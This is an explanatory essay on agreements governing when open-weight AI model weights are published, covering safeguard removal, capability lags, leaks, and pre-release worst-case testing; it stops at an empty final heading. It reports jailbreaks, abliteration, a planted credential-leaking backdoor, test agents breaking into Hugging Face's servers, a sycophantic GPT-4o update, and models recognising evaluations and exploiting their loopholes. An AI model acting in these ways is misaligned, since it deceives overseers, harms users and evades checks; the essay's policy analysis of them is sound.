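# Release agreements for open-weight AI models: testing, withholding and delay before the weights are published

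## What releasing a model's weights does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study and change the model without asking the company that built it. Some leading developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models, while others, including Anthropic, keep theirs private. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how long publication can continue as models get better at dangerous work such as breaking into computer networks. Agreements on when to publish are one way to handle that disagreement.

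People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most developers publish neither the training data nor the code that produced the model. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Models can be more or less open, but the weights matter most for control because they are enough to run the model and to alter it.

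The usual alternative to release is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users query the model over the internet. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only in this way. Some companies, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, also sell hosted access to models whose weights they have published. Only publishing the weights counts as a release, because it gives other people a copy of the model.

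### What the developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests for signs of abuse, filter inputs and outputs, change the model when someone finds a fault, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could have helped biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

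*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the fault had been in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August, the company could not have done the same. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and nobody has a reliable way to stop existing copies from being run or shared. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but only users who chose to switch would have benefited.

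A developer also cannot enforce its filters after release, because they are separate programs that run on the server between the user and the model. It can publish the filters with the weights, and a careful business may install them, but anyone else can leave them out. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies that run open-weight models to expect to supply such controls themselves.

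The developer also loses control over what circulates under the model's name. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the altered model inside a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the backdoor's trigger appeared.

Hosted access is still not fully secure. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and a hosting company often sees little of what its customers do with the output. But a developer that has kept the weights can respond to what it learns. It can also publish them later, a step that cannot be undone.

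### Removing the safeguards that remain

Some safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. A related technique, abliteration, edits out the part of the model that produces refusals. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers publish weights, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

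People can weaken a model's safeguards without bad intent. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. Sometimes people can get past the safeguards without any fine-tuning. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

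Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions, and did it by tampering with the model's standing instructions. This is weak evidence against open weights in particular, since similar tricks work on closed models. With open weights, though, anyone could repeat the exercise on a private machine and Moonshot would never know.

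Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is therefore to make removing them difficult. The more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to uncover. Several teams have reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons topics by filtering out whole fields of science, but another team found that its filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

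The largest open-weight models are expensive to run and fine-tune because they need substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Cost is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result to everyone else who is able to run it.

### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

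In late September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed four Chinese models among the most capable open-weight models: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. OpenAI, Meta and Google also publish some open-weight models, but do not release the weights of their flagship models.

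The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones matters a great deal for any agreement to hold weights back, because it measures how long a capability exists only under some company's control. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI ran its own hacking tests on two models. The most recent figures, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), are based on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

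| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking: GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability: Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

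These lags depend on when they are measured, because they grow every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 a month later. Developers may also have had equally strong models in private for some time before selling access to them, which would make the true lag longer. The essay *how far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though it adds that some private testers may have run open-weight models through outside hosts that degrade them.

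The gap also varied by model and task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months understates V4-Pro's gap on that test. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. However, its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and think they slightly underestimated them.

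The gap has narrowed by AISI's tests, which had put it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Epoch's general figure went from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is close to flat. The October hacking figure comes from different tests than AISI's, so comparing the two does not show that the gap widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* includes a forecast that Chinese models will slip to as much as nine months behind as the United States tightens rules on renting chips and American companies get better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. That is a guess about the effect of recent policies, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days do not yet support it.

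In late 2026, open-weight models seem to trail the best closed models by about three months on general ability and six or seven on hacking. The hacking figure is more useful here because a release agreement would be about dangerous abilities. Even with the shorter lag, an open-weight release rarely introduces a new capability. It usually makes an existing one available without a company's controls. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, though who gains more from a delay is disputed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM-5.3 had already turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six versions at roughly $1,000 each.

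### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing weights is strong, and a good part of it rests on the same loss of control. A provider can alter or retire a hosted model that a company has built on, but it cannot do this to the company's own copy. The company can also keep its data on its own premises, work without an internet connection, and fine-tune the model for a language or trade that the original developer ignored.

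Releasing the weights gives researchers access that a hosted service normally does not. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research, though it also warns about the risks of release. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check whether a model behaves as its developer claims.

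Open-weight models also compete with closed ones on price, which lowers costs for legitimate users and attackers alike. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the digital bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. In AISI's testing, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

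The most contested benefit of releasing weights is that defenders can use them against cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, objects in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*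 that attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than institutions such as hospitals can adapt.

The Hugging Face case deserves weight because safeguards on closed models got in a defender's way. But it is one incident, at a company with unusual expertise in AI, and a closed developer could in principle meet the same need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model. Papadatos's point about hospitals seems harder to answer.

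### Release agreements and their possible parties

A release agreement sets out when developers may release weights, and is made among developers or between developers and a government. It might require testing first, forbid release above a stated level of dangerous ability, or allow only hosted access for some months. It differs from a company's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite by itself. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together falls between the two, because an outside body helped write the rules but no developer has made a commitment to another.

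The obvious parties are the companies that publish the strongest weights, which today are mainly Chinese. An agreement among American developers alone would do little at present. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so if Amazon withheld Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available. Closed developers already keep their weights private, but they could contribute tests and early information about what is coming.

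Governments could join the agreements as parties or back the companies that do. Beijing's support has played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), which suggests that it has some influence over them. Hedlin argues that the United States should build its own frontier open-weight models before it proposes shared rules, since China could otherwise see the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. He is probably right about how the proposal would look, but the United States would then be releasing more models that can't be recalled in order to negotiate over such models.

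Public testing bodies such as AISI would more likely act as referees of a release agreement than as parties to it. To do so, they would have to test models before the weights are published. In July, AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights.

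## Where an agreement can take hold before, at and after release

An agreement could set rules for how a developer trains a model, stores the weights, decides whether to publish them and licenses them. It could also cover what happens after release, when the developer can ask websites to take copies down and hosting platforms can refuse to carry them. The argument for focusing on the release itself is that outsiders can see it. But by then nobody can stop it, so rules that apply only at release can punish a breach but not prevent it. Earlier rules could prevent a breach, but they are harder to check because outsiders see little of what a company does with a model before release.

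| Point | Who can observe a breach | Who can stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, and perhaps its supplier of computing power | The developer or the supplier | Yes, by deleting or retraining the model |
| Custody of the weights | The developer, if it keeps good logs | The developer and anyone it has given a copy | Only until a copy gets out |
| Release decision | The developer beforehand, everyone afterwards | The developer | No |
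| Licence terms | Often nobody, because people use the model in private | A court, if it can identify and reach the user | For one user at a time |
| Takedown requests | Anyone who finds a copy | The site that hosts the copy | For that copy only |
| Hosting platforms | The platform and its users | The platform | On that platform only |

### Training and custody

A broken rule is easiest to correct during training, because nobody outside the developer has a copy of the weights. A developer that used hazardous biology data it had promised to leave out, for example, can delete the weights or start again. However, other developers would rarely find out. A company that rents out chips can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not normally what the customer is training. Proof-of-training methods would let a developer demonstrate that a model went through a training process with certain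 properties, but Casper and colleagues count them among the field's open problems.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested a model either. When DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run tests and kept the results private, and that outsiders could not know. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same complaint about the whole industry, saying that outsiders cannot check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Rules about training or testing would therefore need inspectors inside the companies, or records that developers share with each other. Competitors would find it hard to agree to either, particularly when some are American and some Chinese.

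Between training and release, the rule to enforce is that the weights stay where they are. Meta failed at this in 2023. It announced LLaMA, a language model, in late February and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The model then spread through torrents, which let users download a file from one another instead of from a central server, CyberScoop reported. Meta did not deny the leak to Vice, and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred from who was supposed to have the model that someone with early access had most likely passed it on.

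A developer can contain unauthorised access more easily if it lets outsiders use a model without giving them the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability, and was soon investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The report concerned use of the model, not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still close the accounts involved. If each company had held the weights, one dishonest employee could have made the model permanently public.

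Developers could also give partners less than the full set of weights, but none of the methods looks ready. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. Attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much harder this gets as the model or the hidden share grows. Locking a model to particular secure chips requires specialised hardware. Users could also hold an encrypted model and rely on the developer to prepare every input, but existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has. For now, hosted access is the practical way to let outsiders test a model whose weights must not leak.

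### Telling a leak from a release

Custody also matters because a developer could stage a leak. A company that has promised to withhold a model, but wants the attention and users a release would bring, could let a copy slip out through a customer and then express regret. The other parties to the agreement would see only the weights on the internet and the company's claim to be a victim.

The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a deliberate release. An anonymous user posted files called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and a link to them appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model expected instructions in the same format as Mistral's models. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for publishing models without announcement. A few days later its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that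 an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, in a version compressed to run on weaker hardware, according to VentureBeat. He left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding removal.

There is no evidence that Mensch's account was false, and Mistral had broken no agreement. But his relaxed response would have been much the same if the company had wanted the model to become public. He also said the copy carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral traced it, though outsiders had to take his word for the source.

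Researchers are fairly good at working out which model a set of files came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that indicate whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. A developer can also plant a watermark. Some watermarks depend on a special procedure for generating text, which anyone running the model can switch off. More durable ones are part of the weights, either as an unusual behaviour the model shows in response to a trigger or as a faint pattern of noise across its parameters. Developers still struggle to make these marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

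All of this helps to identify the model, but not who uploaded the files or whether the company approved. If each customer's copy had a different watermark, a leaked copy would point to one customer. The developer could cheat by leaking a file with a customer's watermark, so a neutral party would have to apply the watermarks and record which customer received which one.

A simpler rule would hold the developer responsible whenever the weights of a withheld model become public, however they got out. The developer would then gain nothing by staging a leak and would have good reason to guard the files. But the rule would be harsh on a developer whose weights were stolen, and it could make developers unwilling to give weights to outside testers. Some leniency seems necessary, because otherwise the first genuine theft could end the agreement. The agreement could be more lenient if the developer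 reported the loss quickly and its access logs were in order.

### The release decision

Most releases are easy to attribute because companies deliberately publish the weights under their own names. It is harder to stop a bad release decision in time, and even a company with a rule against such a decision can fail to stop it.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a press report carried by Slashdot. The team had skipped a required test for toxic text. Android Authority reported that the team apologised and said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people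 had copied the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

The missing test concerned offensive language, so little harm probably followed. But Microsoft's rule was clear, and its researchers had no obvious motive to break it. They broke it because nothing physically prevented them from publishing. An agreement could require a technical control as well as a rule, such as making access to the files or the publishing account depend on approval from two people, one of them outside the team that built the model. That would guard against mistakes and impatient employees, but not against a company whose leadership had decided to break its promise.

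In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a capstone paper at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) points out that governments' advisers already regard restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for using it. There is also no common standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, after hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also note that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A shared rule would do the most good when developers decide whether to release a model, because a single careless developer can undo the restraint of all the others.

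### Licences, takedown requests and hosting platforms

Once the weights are public, the developer's licence still sets out what users may do, but it deters only people who worry about being sued. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this example to show how hard such terms are to enforce. Because people run the models on their own machines, a developer would usually learn of a violation only if the user published something about it. The tests that trace a model's ancestry could help prove a violation, but only once somebody has a copy of the offending model.

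A licence can make it harder to recall a model. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model. When the start-up Runway uploaded it to Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the platform to remove it as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, wrote that the platform did not know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power to train the model. Stability then withdrew its request. When several organisations build a model together, a release agreement would have to settle in advance who has the right to publish it, since providing the computing power evidently did not settle that here.

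An older version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Runway's page for nearly two years. Its makers had trained it using a database that contained links to child sexual abuse images, and Stanford researchers called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed it in August 2024, days after an academic asked why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of models that it no longer maintained.

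Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are still easy to find. Comfy-Org, the organisation behind a popular image-generation tool, put up an archive copy. Its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, states that one of the files has the same hash as Runway's original, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Another user maintains a page that flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* calls a mirror of the deleted one. The licence permitted both to share the model.

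Acting faster does not stop copies from surviving. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, and Meta sent takedown requests soon after the LLaMA leak, but torrents have no central host that can comply. These were all models that many people wanted, so copies may survive less often than these cases suggest. But a model that an agreement had forbidden would probably attract at least as much interest. Takedowns still help, because they make a model harder to find for people who are not determined to get it.

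Platforms can also act on their own initiative, but they do so unevenly. Hugging Face deleted models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. When journalists sent the company a list of models designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Part of the difficulty is that the platform hosts far more models than anyone can check by hand.

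Removing models from one platform can also push them to another. After Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, users organised to move them to Hugging Face in a group with hundreds of members, 404 Media found. Developers can also avoid platforms. Mistral published its first model in 2023 as a torrent link on social media, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. China blocks Hugging Face, so an agreement with that platform alone would not cover downloads inside China, which produces most of the strongest open-weight models.

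A platform could help most just before an upload becomes public, by holding the files until the developer shows that the agreement allows the release. Hugging Face instead left Stable Diffusion 1.5 up behind a warning while it waited for the two companies to respond. One commenter in the thread argued that platforms normally take disputed material down first, because an improper release usually does more harm than an unnecessary delay.

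### What waiting is worth

The commenter's reasoning applies to release decisions generally, since a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take published ones back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), worked out how this asymmetry should affect a decision. They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Only preserving it keeps both choices open, so development has to meet a higher standard than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would set, even for someone indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

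Suppose releasing a model now would bring a gain of 10 units but has a probability *q* of causing a harm of 100. The expected value of releasing it now is 10 − 100*q*. Suppose also that waiting reduces the gain to 7 units but reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release the model only if it is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 7(1 − *q*). Waiting is better when 7 − 7*q* is greater than 10 − 100*q*, which happens when *q* exceeds about 3.2%.

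| Probability of harm | Release now | Wait, then decide | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.00 | 6.86 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 6.65 | 0 |
| 12% | −2.00 | 6.16 | 0 |

A developer that considers only releasing now or never will release whenever the risk is below 10%. Between 3.2% and 10% that is a mistake, because releasing now looks worthwhile on average but waiting is better. Waiting is better only because of what the developer learns. If the delay revealed nothing, its only effect would be to reduce the gain by 3.

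Real delays reveal less than this hypothetical one. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If waiting exposed only half of the dangerous models, the cut-off would rise from 3.2% to about 6.5%. Hosted access during the wait could add evidence that tests miss, since the developer would see what customers try to do with the model.

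Waiting may also reduce the developer's gain by more than 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles about every four months. If a developer held its model back for four months and its rivals did not, it could be competing with models that can handle tasks twice as long. If the delay reduced the gain from 10 to 2, waiting would be better only if the risk were above about 8%.

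Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, argues against holding back releases at all. Its author would let releases continue and expects governments to step in after the first serious harm, because the public resists precautions but accepts restrictions after a disaster. He thinks AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first harm should be small. This argument is more persuasive for hacking, where attacks happen daily and a change would show up quickly, than for biological weapons. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no attack while AI help is still weak. The bigger problem is that restrictions after the first harm would apply only to later models, and the model that caused it would still be on people's machines.

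The best argument for releasing now is that withholding may achieve little if attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. If there is a 50% chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway, the cut-off in the example rises to about 7%. If the chance is 90%, waiting is never the better choice, however dangerous the model is. The same is true if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm and counts only that share. A developer acting alone will often be in both positions, so a promise from one company is worth much less than an agreement that also binds its closest competitors.

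## Testing a model before its weights are released

Testing is the main way a developer can find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights. In a shared testing scheme, a developer would tell the other parties about a planned release, let testers examine the model and keep the weights private until the results arrived. The parties would first have to agree on what to measure, because the usual tests for hosted models miss much of the risk that arises once anyone can download the weights.

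### What the tests need to measure

A company that offers only hosted access can test its whole service, including its filters, because that is what its users will encounter. The same test would make an open-weight model look safer than it is, since users can remove its safeguards. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tried to tamper with 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and succeeded with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

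Tests before release have to measure the worst that a model can do with its filters off and after someone hostile has trained it further. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that prompting a model gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, because another method might get something worse out of it. Testers get closer to the worst case by modifying the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the study of malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models get larger.

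The tests also have to show how much risk the release would add. A model that can help with a dangerous laboratory technique adds little if people can already download another that helps just as much. Testers run the same tests on a reference model, an existing model that represents what people can already get. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

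The comparison helps some developers more than others. If dangerous abilities follow general ability, Amazon could fairly argue that Ergo added little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it on Raschka's measure. Moonshot had a harder case to make for K3.1 Pro, because there may have been no stronger open-weight model to compare it with. Moonshot could cite closed models, but they are only a partial substitute because their developers can still cut off a user.

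Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, models that match them would get standard tests, and models well below them would get a lighter check. This would spare small developers a large expense, because fine-tuning a model to test it takes a lot of computing power. But if the best closed models are dangerous, a model several months behind them may be too, so the parties would also need a limit that doesn't rise as the best models improve.

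### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed example of such testing when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with machine learning expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialised training data. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers did that training, producing one version that almost never refused requests and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

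They compared the results with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
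| Practical know-how about biological threats | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
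| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The results on the long written answers show why testing the released version is not enough. That version scored about zero because it refused every question, but after the extra training it scored higher than the experts, who got roughly 20%. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even though the researchers had built training data to target that weakness.

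The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. An attacker searching public code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

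OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, and it released the weights.

The comparisons overstated the risk added by gpt-oss in one way and probably understated it in another. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get and made gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. But for biology, they compared gpt-oss with an internal version of o3 that complied with harmful requests, as a stand-in for what a determined user might get by tricking the hosted model. Attackers did not have that version, so the study probably overstated how well o3 could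 substitute for gpt-oss. Some scores were also uncertain by several points, which makes a lead of 3 to 5 points hard to interpret.

A larger problem is that small increases add up. If each new model may beat the last by three points on a test, ten releases can raise the score by 30 points without any of them looking significant. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well. Their result also became outdated quickly. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not get through even an easy simulated network unaided, but about a year later GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox fixes into working attacks.

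### Abilities the tests can miss

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might not have drawn out everything gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They also thought that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have made the model more capable. Attackers have more time than testers and can use tools and training methods developed after the release.

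Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. Because Opus 4.6 is hosted, Anthropic can still monitor its use, but an open-weight developer with the same inconclusive results could not.

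Testers can also reach different answers because they assume different attackers. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing starts, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. *TamperBench* (2026), a project that compares attacks on models' safeguards, found that studies of defences differ in their choice of attacks, assumed attackers and measures of success. If an agreement doesn't specify these, a developer could pass by assuming an attacker with one computer and only a weekend to work. The parties should therefore set a minimum budget and set of tools for the testers, and assume a capable attacker, since less capable attackers can download what a capable one makes.

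Some models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release harder. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for internal signs that models recognise a test. Across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, these signs grew stronger with size in a regular pattern. The models that a release agreement would cover are much larger, so testers should expect the problem to be worse there, although a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily hide its abilities.

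Testers who have the weights can deal with this better than those who can only send prompts. They can look for the internal signs that Chaudhary and colleagues measured. They can also train the model on the dangerous task itself, which probably makes it harder for the model to hold back.

### How developers test today

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, argues that most existing test practices were designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. It proposes four criteria for testing that accounts for those risks, and applies them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

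The American company Thinking Machines did more than most before it released its Inkling models in July 2026. It ran its own tests, brought in outside testers and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, as it explains in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Four organisations had early access to Inkling:

- FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
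- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.
- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including on suicide and child safety.

None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The fine-tuned versions did not offer new help with weapons or hacking either. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, but said this reasoning would have to change as its models approached the frontier.

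Each of the four testers covered a separate subject. Only FAR.AI tested the abilities that matter most for a release agreement, so no other outside tester repeated its work. Thinking Machines' post also gives conclusions without scores, and does not explain how long the testers had or whether they could modify the weights. The company's conclusion may well be right, since stronger open-weight models already existed, but a rival would have to take most of it on trust, which a shared procedure is meant to avoid.

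### Running a shared test, step by step

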